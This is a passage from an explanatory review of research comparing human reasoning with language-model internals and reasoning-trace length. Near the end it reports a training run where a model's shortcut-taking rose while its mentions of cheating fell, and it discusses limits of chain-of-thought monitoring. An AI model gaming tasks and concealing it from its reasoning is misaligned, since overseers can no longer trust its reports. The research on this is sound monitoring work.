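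Hu and colleagues checked the tuned lens on the models that had one, and it predicted human behaviour about as well as the logit lens did. That is reassuring for the second experiment, but it doesn't show that Chicago's early lead would also appear with the tuned lens.

The tuned lens can also bias the result, because researchers train it to match the model's final answer. In Deng's tests, a tuned lens trained on similar prompts showed a smaller early preference for the wrong answer, while one trained on general text showed the preference again. Deng takes this to mean that the first lens had learned to correct the preference it was supposed to detect.

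### The missing intervention

Hu and colleagues took readings from the models without intervening on them, so their evidence is correlational. The next step would be to ablate the parts that raise the probability of "Springfield" in the later layers.

Deng's study comes closest to this, though it has no human data. Deng removed everything that the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream. On the negation pairs, the accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters fell only from 98% to 95%. As one would expect, the new errors were concentrated among items with a strong early preference for the wrong answer. In the third of items where this preference was strongest, 11% changed, compared with none in the third where it was weakest. On sentences about who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%.

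When Deng instead stored the weights with less precision, which damages the whole network slightly, the errors had no relation to the early preference. This suggests that the affected items weren't just harder ones that would fail after any damage. Pruning parts of the middle layers, however, caused errors on the same kind of item, so the effect isn't confined to late layers.

Most answers were still right without the late layers, and the small drop in accuracy counts against the idea that these layers do the correcting. In these models, the right answer usually moved ahead of the competing answers around the middle of the network and stayed ahead, so ablating the late layers did not undo most reversals. A better test would find the layer where each reversal happens and ablate the heads and MLPs responsible.

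Deng's fine-tuning results suggest another test, this time involving people. Two copies of a small Qwen model both reached 100% accuracy on new items, but ordinary fine-tuning nearly tripled the early preference for the wrong answer in one copy, while a penalty on that preference cut it by two thirds in the other. Researchers could fine-tune two copies on questions about capitals in the same way and compare how well each predicts people's backspaces and response times. If the copy without Chicago's early lead predicted them just as well, that lead was not why the model resembled people.

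### Two stages and two processes

Even a real reversal wouldn't show that a model contains two processes like those in dual-process theory. If an association with Chicago adds to the residual stream at layer 2 and the fact about Springfield adds to it at layers 3 and 4, the leading answer can change from Chicago to Springfield without anything monitoring or overruling the first answer. Psychologists who favour a single process could describe people similarly, as accumulating evidence until one option wins.

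One result from Hu and colleagues favours this simpler picture. They classified layers by how each changes the two answers' scores. A layer that widens Springfield's advantage by 2.5 could mainly boost the right answer, adding 2.0 to Springfield and taking 0.5 from Chicago, or mainly suppress the wrong one, adding 0.5 to Springfield and taking 2.0 from Chicago. They found no layers of the second kind. The reversal therefore seems to come from promoting Springfield, whereas one would expect a process that inhibits a habitual response to suppress Chicago.

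Layers also differ from human thinking time because a person can stop at the first answer that comes to mind, while a forward pass normally runs through every layer. Settling on an answer in a late layer therefore adds no computation. Hu and colleagues don't match particular layers to particular moments in human thought, and they leave open whether a forward pass resembles one person or the average of many. If half of people think of Springfield at once and the other half start with Chicago before switching to Springfield, the average will show a gradual shift that no individual went through.

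If two separate processes produce the competing answers, ablating the components that favour Chicago early on should not prevent Springfield's later rise, and ablating the components that retrieve Springfield should not remove Chicago's early lead. If the same heads and MLPs drive both, the model has one process whose output changes with depth.

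## Attention heads behind human-like reasoning errors

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked people whether a stew on a table gets warmer or colder when Ali turns on the stove. Fewer than 1% chose the intended answer, which is "colder" because the stew isn't on the stove. When the stew was replaced with coffee, 79% chose "colder". This experiment is the basis of *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*.

Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people and language models mostly answer such questions by matching the whole situation to familiar patterns, and make little use of an abstract model of how heat works. To test this, they looked for the attention heads that cause models to make human-like errors.

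### Everyday scenarios

The main set has 433 short prompts in 11 categories. Some are about changes to objects, such as whether a glass breaks, and others are about directions, such as whether a painting is behind someone who has turned around. Each prompt has a blank and two options for filling it. In some prompts the blank is the outcome, and in others it is the cause, as in "Ali bumps the BLANK. The glass breaks."

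The 142 participants chose the intended answer 71% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) did better, but their errors were less like people's. Of the 42 open models, Gemma 4 12B matched people best, although it was right only 61% of the time. Across the 22 combinations of category and prompt format, its preference for the right answer correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy. For example, both did somewhat worse when a painting was north of Ali than when a city was, even though turning around doesn't change either direction.

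When a second group of people saw some questions twice, their two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.60, so people's errors weren't just lapses of attention. But it's debatable whether some of them were errors. Mentioning the stove would be pointless in a story about stew unless the stew were on it, so people may reasonably assume that it is. They may not assume this about coffee because fewer people heat coffee on a stove. If so, letting the content affect their answers would be a sensible way to guess what the writer meant.

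### Sorting the heads

Studdiford and Lupyan changed each prompt in two ways. A *content* change, such as replacing "painting" with "vase", leaves the right answer the same. An *abstraction* change, such as replacing "North" with "South", alters it. They then estimated what would happen if they patched a head's activations from the changed prompt into a run on the original:

$$\Delta = D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{patched}}$$

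Here $D$ is the log-odds of the right answer over the wrong one. If patching lowers $D$ from 3.0 to 2.2, $\Delta$ is 0.8. The researchers averaged $\Delta$ over all prompts for each kind of change and ranked the heads by the difference between the two averages. *Content-sensitive* heads have a high average for content changes relative to abstraction changes, and *abstraction-sensitive* heads have the reverse. The content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers.

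"Abstraction-sensitive" is a loose label, since a head could meet the criterion by responding to the word "North" without representing direction in general. The estimates also count only a head's direct contribution to the final answer, so they could miss a head that acts through later heads, although they agreed closely with real ablations on these prompts.

### Predicting and disrupting the match with people

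To find out which heads carry information about human errors, the researchers trained probes to predict people's accuracy from the heads' activations. They trained each probe on all the prompts except the one it was tested on. With six or more heads, probes on content-sensitive heads explained 6 to 11 percentage points more of the variance in people's accuracy than probes on abstraction-sensitive heads did. When the researchers controlled for category, prompt format, word frequency and GPT-2's surprisal, the advantage was at most 5 points.

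They then wrote 96 prompts from six templates, changing only a noun within each template, as with the stew and the coffee. Three content-sensitive heads and the template together explained most of the variance in people's accuracy, though some of that comes from differences between templates. Here the content-sensitive heads explained 10 to 18 points more of the variance than the abstraction-sensitive heads did.

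Ablation gave a similar result on the main set. In a regression controlling for the number of heads removed, Gemma's correlation with people was 0.21 lower after ablating content-sensitive heads than after ablating random ones. Across 15 models, the difference was 0.12. Ablating abstraction-sensitive heads lowered the correlation about as little as ablating random heads. General damage to the models might explain part of the larger drop from ablating content-sensitive heads, because across the 15 models this also reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads. The accuracy estimates for Gemma 4 12B show the opposite pattern, so general damage is a less likely explanation for that model.

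Within each template, the 96 prompts differ only in the noun, so a head that doesn't respond to the noun can't predict which prompts people get wrong. Any match with human errors had to come from some content-sensitive part of the model, which makes the result less surprising than it looks. The design did not guarantee that the nouns that mislead the model would also tend to mislead people, and the correlation was only moderate (0.40 for Gemma).

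Studdiford and Lupyan did not predict any specific human error before observing it. They collected the main human data in January 2025, before Gemma 4 came out. Each probe made its prediction without using people's accuracy on that prompt, but the researchers already had that figure. They designed the 96 prompts to test whether an irrelevant noun is enough to change people's answers, but this design doesn't identify which nouns will change them. A stronger test would use the probes to choose new nouns that should mislead people, and then test those nouns on people.

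### A circuit for syllogisms

Syllogisms have a clearer right answer than stories about stew, and researchers have traced more of the computation. To complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", a model has to write C, even though it has already read "All A are B". Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, found that GPT-2 Medium does this in four steps:

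1. Some heads favour B, because the last few words repeat the start of the first premise. They behave much like induction heads.
2. Other heads detect that B, the middle term, appears in both premises.
3. A head in layer 11 attends to the second B and writes a signal against B at the position of C.
4. Later heads carry information from there to the end of the text, and C overtakes B.

The third step suppresses a tempting answer. Hu and colleagues did not find this suppression in any layer, but they classified whole layers on different tasks, so they could have missed a single head like this one. Studdiford and Lupyan's method of estimating direct effects could also easily miss the head, because it writes to a position in the middle of the text.

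Kim and colleagues tested whether the circuit is *necessary*, by ablating its heads, and whether it is *sufficient*, by ablating all the other heads:

| Type of argument | Example | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | All A are B. All B are C. | Yes | Yes |
| True premises | All men are humans. All humans are mortal. | Yes | Yes |
| False premises | All pilots are people. All people are blond. | Yes | No |

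With false premises, the circuit alone couldn't restore the model's performance, so other heads must contribute. Kim and colleagues think these heads bring in world knowledge. To check, they changed the subject of the argument, which shouldn't affect the model's preference for the right answer over the middle term. The change made almost no difference when the terms were letters, but when they were words, the preference fell by 0.66 logits on average. This effect varied widely between arguments, with a standard deviation of 1.27. The researchers did not identify the heads responsible, so this part of the account is an inference from what the circuit can't do.

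The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four forms of syllogism on which the model was at least 60% accurate. On the other 11 valid forms, the circuit usually failed one of these tests, and the model's accuracy was as low as 4%. Similar suppression appeared in larger Pythia models and Llama 3.2 1B, while Qwen models suppressed the middle term at the last token instead.

Kim and colleagues note that a human expert would apply rules of logic, whereas this circuit corrects an early mistake. But most people aren't experts, and the study has no human data. If people do something similar, they should be drawn towards B before settling on C. Researchers could test this by tracking mouse movements, as they did for whales and fish.

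### Steering models away from content effects

If world knowledge interferes with a logical process, removing the interference should make models more accurate. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, using syllogisms that varied in validity and plausibility. They averaged a model's activations over arguments it judged correctly, subtracted the average over those it judged wrongly, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations about three quarters of the way through the layers.

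They measured the content effect by averaging two kinds of gap in accuracy: between plausible and implausible arguments, and between valid and invalid ones of equal plausibility. The table gives results without examples in the prompt, at the best steering strength for each model:

| Model | Accuracy before and after | Content effect before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2%, 73.6% | 44.0, 6.4 |
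| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3%, 85.1% | 30.8, 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0%, 83.3% | 8.5, 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9%, 89.9% | 5.4, 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8%, no gain | 17.5, no gain |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.3%, no gain | 7.1, no gain |

In the two failures, steering one way generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and steering the other way improved it on invalid ones. The vector therefore seems to be partly pushing the model towards answering "valid" or "invalid", rather than making it ignore plausibility.

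Valentino and colleagues got around this by choosing the steering direction separately for each argument. They compared the argument's activations with stored examples, checked whether the nearest ones were mostly valid or invalid, and steered accordingly. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy to 92.6% and cut its content effect to 4.0, but did not change Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy. The method in effect reads the right answer from the activations and steers the model toward it. The gain for Llama shows that its activations contained information about validity that the model wasn't using, but the method doesn't identify what prevented the model from using it.

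The researchers chose the steering strengths with the highest ratio of accuracy to content effect, which can favor a less accurate model. When the prompt included examples, the "best" strength for Llama 3.1 8B reduced its accuracy from 40.6% to 30.7%. Side effects on ordinary text were small for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but Gemma 2 9B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 9% in English and 12% in Chinese. On another test of deductive reasoning, steering raised the Llama and Qwen models' scores by about 3 to 4 points but lowered Gemma's from 62.2% to 52.2%.

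### Heads that treat words as variables

Other tasks leave little room for world knowledge. In "light cat light, table water table, river spoon", the next word should be "river", because each group follows the pattern ABA. Psychologists have used patterns like this to argue that people process symbols, including in experiments with seven-month-old infants. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such sequences of random tokens to Llama 3 70B, which completed 95% of them correctly. They found three kinds of head:

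- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, notice that the second "light" matches the first and mark it as an A.
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, use the earlier groups to predict that the next item is an A.
- **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, look up which word is the A in the current group and copy "river".

The researchers separated roles from words by patching activations between sequences that had the same word in different roles. Patching should make no difference if a head represents only the word, but patching the first two kinds of head shifted the model's answer to the other rule. Ablating any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. In a control that ablated the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, the researchers had to remove almost all the heads to get that effect. The symbolic induction heads were mostly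 different from ordinary induction heads.

This is good evidence that a language model can treat words as variables, although imperfectly. The outputs of the first two kinds of head still carried some information about the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this leftover information might explain content effects in models, and that human brains may process symbols in a similarly approximate way, but they did not test either idea. Researchers could test the first by measuring how much of this information remains on each problem and checking whether it predicts errors.

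### Learning rules from examples

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared people and models on a harder kind of rule learning. The learner must work out which shapes a made-up word like "wudsy" describes, using feedback on earlier shapes. The 112 rules range from "blue" to "same colour as another object". On the last quarter of the shapes, Gemma 7B was right 84.0% of the time, and people 83.5%.

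The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma on people's answers. On new lists of shapes, it explained 84.8% of the variance in people's answers, more than a Bayesian model that searches through combinations of logical operators. A copy of Gemma fine-tuned on the correct answers learned the rules better but explained only 57.6%, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the match with people. The match also held for 20 rules left out of the fine-tuning, though these shared parts with rules that were included. Fine-tuning on other rules made almost no difference on rules about which colour is in the majority or minority.

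The model never learned "same colour as another object", a rule people picked up. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to state its rules, it recovered none of the rules that involve comparing objects. It tended to list combinations it had seen, such as "large circle or medium triangle". Loo and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes do this too, in which case what looks like rule-following would be closer to pattern matching.

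David Badre, a cognitive scientist at Brown who wasn't involved, told The Brown Daily Herald that the results suggest the networks rely on "similar underlying computations". The study measured only behaviour, so it can't establish that. The behavioural match also doesn't hold on every task. Bazigaran and Sohn's *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* used the number game, in which players infer a concept from a few example numbers, and found that a Bayesian model captured people's answers better than language models did. People switched flexibly between rules and similarity, while language models relied more on mathematical rules and needed more examples.

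### Do the two kinds of processing conflict?

The findings on pattern matching and on symbols are compatible because they come from tasks that favor different strategies. Random tokens have no useful associations, so a model has to track their roles. In everyday situations, the content usually helps. For example, it helps to know that glasses break and books don't. Studdiford and Lupyan give this as the reason people and models rely on patterns, but they don't deny that both can represent abstract structure.

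Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, show that training data can determine whether a network learns a rule or just which tokens go with which role. They trained small transformers on ABA and ABB sequences, then swapped the internal representation of A for that of B and counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. When any token could play either role in training, the network switched 98% of the time. When each token always played the same role, it almost never switched. It still answered nearly all ordinary test questions correctly, because it could use the learned link between tokens and roles instead of the rule.

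More varied data favoured the symbolic solution. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, raising the number of rules from 2 to 10 increased the switching rate from 5% to 95%. Some networks began with the statistical solution and developed the symbolic one only after much more training.

Both kinds of processing can also operate on the same problem and may then conflict. Kim and colleagues' circuit is still necessary when an argument says that all people are blond, but something outside it affects the answer. Nobody has yet tested how much these sets of heads overlap. Researchers could ablate Yang and colleagues' symbolic heads while Llama 3 70B answers the questions about stew and coffee. If its accuracy fell most on the prompts that people get right, that would suggest that these heads normally suppress the associations.

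### Shared mechanism or shared statistics

People and models might make the same errors because they process content in a similar way, or only because both have learned that stew goes on stoves. Any system that has learned this association could say that the stew gets warmer, whatever its internal steps.

Studdiford and Lupyan's controls for word frequency and GPT-2's surprisal don't rule out this second explanation. They measure how predictable the wording is, which can differ from how strongly people associate stew with stoves. Ablation shows which heads the model needs to respond as people do, but not whether anything in the brain works like those heads.

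Li and Webb's results also make it harder to infer a mechanism from behaviour. Multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention heads, depended on training data in the same way as transformers. After biased training, they failed when the roles of tokens were reversed if the vocabulary was small, but succeeded if it was large. The same training statistics can therefore produce the same errors in different architectures. Li and Webb also find signs of similar symbolic representations in both architectures, so people and models could still share a computation at a more abstract level than attention heads.

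The best evidence that people and transformers share something beyond language comes from *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026), an experiment that controlled what both learned. It trained 530 people and a set of transformers on the same kind of rule-learning task, varied how diverse or repetitive the examples were, and tested whether learners applied the rule to new cases or recalled old ones. People and transformers responded to these changes in very similar ways. The transformers can't have learned this by imitating human text, so the result points to a similarity in how the two learn from data.

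Shared statistics are currently the simpler explanation for the errors about stew and coffee. Researchers could test this explanation by teaching people and several kinds of network an invented association, such as that one made-up object usually goes on a made-up device, and then asking about cases where it doesn't. If every network that learned the association predicted people's errors equally well, the attention heads would add nothing to the explanation.

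## Length of model reasoning and human response time

People take longer to solve 47 + 38 than 4 + 3, and a reasoning model usually writes more before answering the harder sum. If human response time and the length of a model's reasoning rise together across problems, the number of tokens in a chain of thought might be the model's counterpart of thinking time.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested this idea in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). They gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven kinds, then timed the people and counted the tokens the models wrote before answering. They counted tokens because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on how much reasoning a problem requires, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models. ARC puzzles, in which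 the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, took the most.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the number of reasoning tokens used by DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, correlated with human response times at an average of 0.57 within tasks and at 0.97 across tasks.

### Seven averages

The correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is calculated from only seven points, each the average of a whole task. If the points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.80 to 1.00, so chance is not the main concern. But two of the seven tasks are arithmetic, one written in digits and one in words, so they are hardly independent.

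The bigger weakness is that task averages hide differences between individual problems. A program that wrote 100 tokens for any sum, 500 for any syllogism and 5,000 for any ARC puzzle would write as much for an easy syllogism as for a hard one, but the correlation between its token counts and human response times across tasks could still be close to 1. The tasks also differ in more than difficulty. An ARC puzzle has far more to read and fill in than a sum, so almost any measure that grows with the size of a problem would put these two tasks in the right order.

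The correlations within tasks avoid most of this because they compare problems of the same kind. A correlation of 0.57 means trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times. The correlation is much weaker on some tasks. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the ARC data and found correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models.

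### Three objections and their replies

PNAS, the journal that published the study, printed three critical letters in 2026, along with replies from de Varda and colleagues.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues objected that a correlation doesn't show that the extra text does anything. They varied the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about "2 + 2 = ?". They concluded that it may have learned templates for how much to write rather than adjusting its effort to the problem. De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length is linked to accuracy and grows with specific sources of difficulty, such as carrying in addition. They treat 2 + 2 as a floor effect, with length growing from a low minimum. This is a good answer to the claim that length doesn't depend on difficulty, but it doesn't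 settle whether the model works out how much effort a problem needs or recognises a type of problem that called for long answers in training.

Y. Hu argued that a reasoning trace may be "performative scaffolding", which helps the model produce its next tokens without faithfully representing its computation. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces don't have to be faithful for their length to predict how long people take to respond. That seems right, since the amount of scrap paper someone uses can indicate how hard they found a problem even if nobody can read the notes. But on this defence, the content of a trace is no longer evidence of how the model solved the problem.

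In the third letter, Dujmović argued that correlated behaviour isn't enough to conclude that two systems share a mechanism. Dujmović's example was a bird and a car, which both take longer to cover a longer distance but move in very different ways. Dujmović's work on similarity analysis made the same point about brain activity. De Varda and colleagues accepted that their result doesn't establish a shared algorithm, and called it "an empirical phenomenon worth explaining".

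They now place the similarity at the *rational* level, which is close to Marr's computational level. On this view, people and reasoning models both face problems where extra work improves the answer, and both have learned to work more on harder ones. This is a partial retreat from the suggestion that models think like people. When the study came out, the researchers told MIT News that they still wanted to know whether models and brains use similar representations. They also suspected that the real computation happens in an abstract space outside language, because traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right.

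### Do models allocate effort sensibly?

The rational claim is easier to defend than the claim of a shared algorithm, but it can also be tested. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a study in which Zhang and colleagues compared ten reasoning models with an ideal in which solving two problems together takes about as much reasoning as solving them separately. The researchers combined 250 pairs of maths problems, and every model's token counts for the pairs were far from the sum of its counts for the individual problems.

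DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and square the result, although the second task includes the first. Its accuracy on the longer task was also 12.5% lower. Most models did write more for harder versions of a single task, and the correlation with human times requires only this pattern.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on solutions whose length was close to the sum of the parts. Accuracy rose on all six benchmarks, by 3 to 11.2 percentage points, more than with ordinary fine-tuning. The original allocation of reasoning therefore probably led the models to some wrong answers. The study had no human participants, though, and people may not meet this ideal either.

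Wang found a difference between people and models that the correlation across problems does not show. He distinguished noticing that a problem is hard from deciding how long to persist with it, and compared successful and failed attempts at the same ARC puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones.

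Some people seem to have given up early. Among people's failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid, while the slowest quarter had 79. The models' failed traces contained more words like "wait" and "actually" than successful traces of the same length.

Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the model comparison is between different models on the same puzzle. Part of the pattern could arise because models that are worse at ARC also write more. Results on intuitive-reasoning problems were in the same direction, but on relational reasoning (such as "A is taller than B"), successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately. The relational reasoning results are uncertain because each model made only five to eight errors on that task.

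Wang explains the difference with a rule from the theory of rational decisions about thinking. It is worth taking another step if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \mid s_t\bigr] > \kappa$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the expected value of stopping now with the best answer so far, and $\kappa$ is the penalty for taking one more step. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points and another minute would raise the chance of finding it from 40% to 45%. The minute adds 0.5 points on average, so a person who values the minute at more than that should stop.

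A person and a model can find the same puzzle equally hard and still stop at different times, because they may expect different amounts of progress or value time differently. A model trained with little or no penalty for length would have little reason to give up. Wang proposes running the same model on the same problem repeatedly with random token budgets to test whether the extra text improves the model's chances of success.

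### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang tried a simpler version, using the low, medium and high effort settings of GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on six of the seven tasks. The average correlation between reasoning length and human response time within tasks was about 0.51 at every setting, and the correlation across tasks was about 0.89. They conclude that models learn how to allocate effort during training, and that the setting only limits how much they write.

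However, the effort setting hardly changed how much the models wrote. On both arithmetic tasks, token counts were practically the same at low and high effort. The difference was larger on tasks with longer traces, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. If the lengths stay the same, their correlation with people's response times must too. Hu and Wang note in their methods that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the manipulation failed.

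The Bayes factors were also inconclusive. The results were about 2.4 times as probable if the setting makes no difference as if it does, which is below the usual threshold of 3 for moderate evidence. The study is therefore better evidence that the setting has little effect than that the match is robust. This also weakens Vankov and colleagues' experiment, because if changing the setting barely alters the amount of text, stable accuracy doesn't show that the text is useless.

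Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more informative. They compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without carrying, two numbers with three, and one digit with two. They made each comparison for problems in digits and in words, for both models and at all three settings, for a total of 48. In 47 of them, the models wrote more for the version people find harder.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because token counts barely changed with the setting, so the 48 comparisons are closer to 16 comparisons repeated three times. Some of the differences are also trivial, since three numbers take more tokens to copy out than two, however hard the sum is. The effect of carrying is better evidence. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern in its token counts. The smaller model didn't,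 so this evidence comes from only one model.

### Copying the text without the match

Developers often train a small reasoning model to imitate a larger model's chains of thought, a form of *distillation*. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the length of a model's reasoning still matches human response time after distillation. The title contrasts a proverb about a man who copied other people's walk and forgot his own with one about a student who surpasses the teacher.

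| Models | Average correlation with human times |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3, a general model | 0.56 |
| Six smaller models without distillation | 0.53 |
| Six distilled counterparts | 0.34 |

The distilled models were more accurate on average than their counterparts (90.0% against 85.7%), so worse task performance doesn't explain the drop. They had learned to write about as much as the teacher overall, but not on the same problems. This is strong evidence that a model can produce long, human-looking reasoning without allocating effort as humans do.

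Hu, Peng and colleagues conclude that the match emerges from reinforcement learning. The table supports that less well, since models without R1's training already reached 0.53. More likely, much of the match comes from ordinary training, R1's reinforcement learning may add some, and imitating R1's text removes some.

The paper also proposes that distilled models write about 2.44 times as much as their counterparts, whatever the problem, but this can't explain the drop. The correlations use the logarithm of the token count, so multiplying every count by 2.44 adds the same constant to every logarithm and leaves the correlation unchanged. The figure also comes from comparing tokens per correct answer between whole models, so it doesn't describe individual problems. Which problems get long answers must have changed, and nobody has yet looked inside the models to find out how.

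### Chains of thought and people's own reports

Y. Hu's objection about unfaithful text has a close parallel in psychology. People explain their choices, but even sincere explanations can be wrong about the real causes, so psychologists treat them as data that need checking. De Varda and colleagues use this parallel in their reply to argue that reasoning traces don't have to be more transparent than people's verbal reports.

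A model's chain of thought is more like a person thinking aloud than explaining a decision afterwards, because the model writes it before the answer and every later token can draw on it. The text can therefore influence the answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the traces affect models' answers but the models don't acknowledge this influence.

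Other work suggests that much of the reasoning text has little influence. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of the reasoning barely reduced performance. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* trained probes to read the final answer from a model's activations, and found that models often keep writing after the probes can already read it. How often this happens depends on the task's difficulty. Stopping the model early cut token use by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy.

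This complicates any comparison with response times. If a probe can read the answer after 300 tokens and the model goes on to write 1,000, it isn't obvious which number to compare with a person's 12 seconds. Researchers could recompute the correlations using only the tokens before the answer becomes readable. If the match with people improved, the later tokens would look like padding. If the match disappeared, it would have come largely from how much models write after settling on an answer. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) trained transformers from scratch to test whether trace length reflects difficulty, and calls the correlation "brittle".

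Training can also make a model's written reasoning a less accurate account of its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

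People who expect punishment for admitting something also learn to keep quiet about it, but the model need not have intended to hide anything, since training made certain words less likely. Google's run was small and not part of any released model, but the comparison run makes it fairly clear that the penalty caused the change. A reward for long or short answers could likewise change trace length without changing the underlying computation.

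Trace length may also become a worse measure as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models whose initial training makes them better at predicting text can also solve more problems without writing out any reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, according to safety researchers, OpenAI's Astra already reasons less in visible text. De Varda and colleagues' result may therefore hold best for models like DeepSeek-R1, which write out much of their reasoning. People also respond quickly when they have memorised an answer, such as the product of 17 and 24, but their response time includes any thinking they do silently, whereas trace length includes only what the model writes.

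### People and models learning a game

A single puzzle gives one response time and one token count, whereas a game gives many of each and requires the player to keep deciding when to stop and think. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar et al., 2026) compared eight reasoning models with 32 people who had learned simple video games in a brain scanner. The objects were coloured squares, and players had to work out which ones to collect, push or avoid. The models received the same information as text.

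Most of the models needed roughly as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while two agents trained by deep reinforcement learning needed far more. The models solved between 11% and 65% of levels, compared with 75% for people. The models also made less use of what they had learned. After a first win, people typically needed 32 steps to win the same level again, while the models needed 45 to 88. Smaller models often repeated their winning route exactly, including its detours.

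The models' activations predicted people's brain activity about ten times as well as the reinforcement learning agents' activations did. The correlations were still low, at 0.07 to 0.10 in visual areas for the best models. Models with random weights did much worse, so the match depends on training.

But this result is not about reasoning, because the researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the game's description, before the model had written anything. Cutting the game's history to a tenth of its length or giving the model fewer hints about the rules hardly affected the match between people and models. Botos and colleagues conclude that people and models represent the current state of the game in a similar way, but that their data do not show that the two plan or learn alike.

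The traces themselves are more relevant to effort. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the most at the start of each attempt and when something happened for the first time, such as contact with a new kind of object, and it wrote little during routine moves. This is what one would expect if the model puts more effort where it is likely to help, but the pattern comes from a single run, and Botos and colleagues did not compare it with people's timing. Researchers could check whether people also pause at these moments. That would be a stricter test than matching seven averages, because the person and the model would be responding to the same events.

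### Looking for a signal that allocates effort

Something inside a reasoning model has to determine, at each token, whether the model continues reasoning or starts its answer. The match with human response times suggests the hypothesis that the model's activations may carry a signal of how much more work the problem needs, which later layers may use to determine when to stop reasoning.

The simplest check for a difficulty signal is to train a probe on the model's activations at the end of the question. If the signal is present at that point, the probe should predict how much the model will write when solving new problems. It should also predict how long people take, and more accurately than question length and task type do. Failure would not rule out the signal, because it may appear only after the model starts working on the problem.

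The signal should then fall when the answer becomes readable and rise when a check fails. Raising it artificially should keep the model working on a problem it has already solved, and lowering it should make the model answer too soon. The direction that Lin and colleagues used to steer thinking speed is a natural candidate for this signal.

Distilled models are a useful comparison because they write long traces, but their trace lengths match human response times poorly. If the hypothesis is right, these models should either lack the signal or have it but not use it to set the length of their answers. A probe and an intervention together could distinguish these two cases.

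Wang's results suggest looking for two signals, one for how hard the problem is and one for how much progress to expect from continuing. A difficulty signal alone would make a model write more on problems that people find hard. Without a usable estimate of progress, the model would also keep writing on puzzles it will fail, where many people give up.

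## From resemblance to a tested mechanism

Many comparisons between people and networks depend on the argument that if a model behaves like people, it probably uses the same mechanism that makes people behave that way. For example, Llama 2 paraphrases sentences after losing its token-copying heads. Some patients with brain damage make similar errors because they still have a route from whole words to meanings, so Llama 2 probably has such a route too.

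This argument is not deductively valid, because both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) gives the example of two clocks that behave identically. Someone who knows only that the first is digital inside can't conclude that the second is too. Rosa Cao's example is two students who both pass an exam, one by understanding the material and the other by cheating.

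Even if a model that used M would behave as people do, a model that behaves as people do may not use M, because other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

### How much a resemblance is worth

An invalid argument can still raise the probability of its conclusion. If R is the resemblance, Bayes' rule gives

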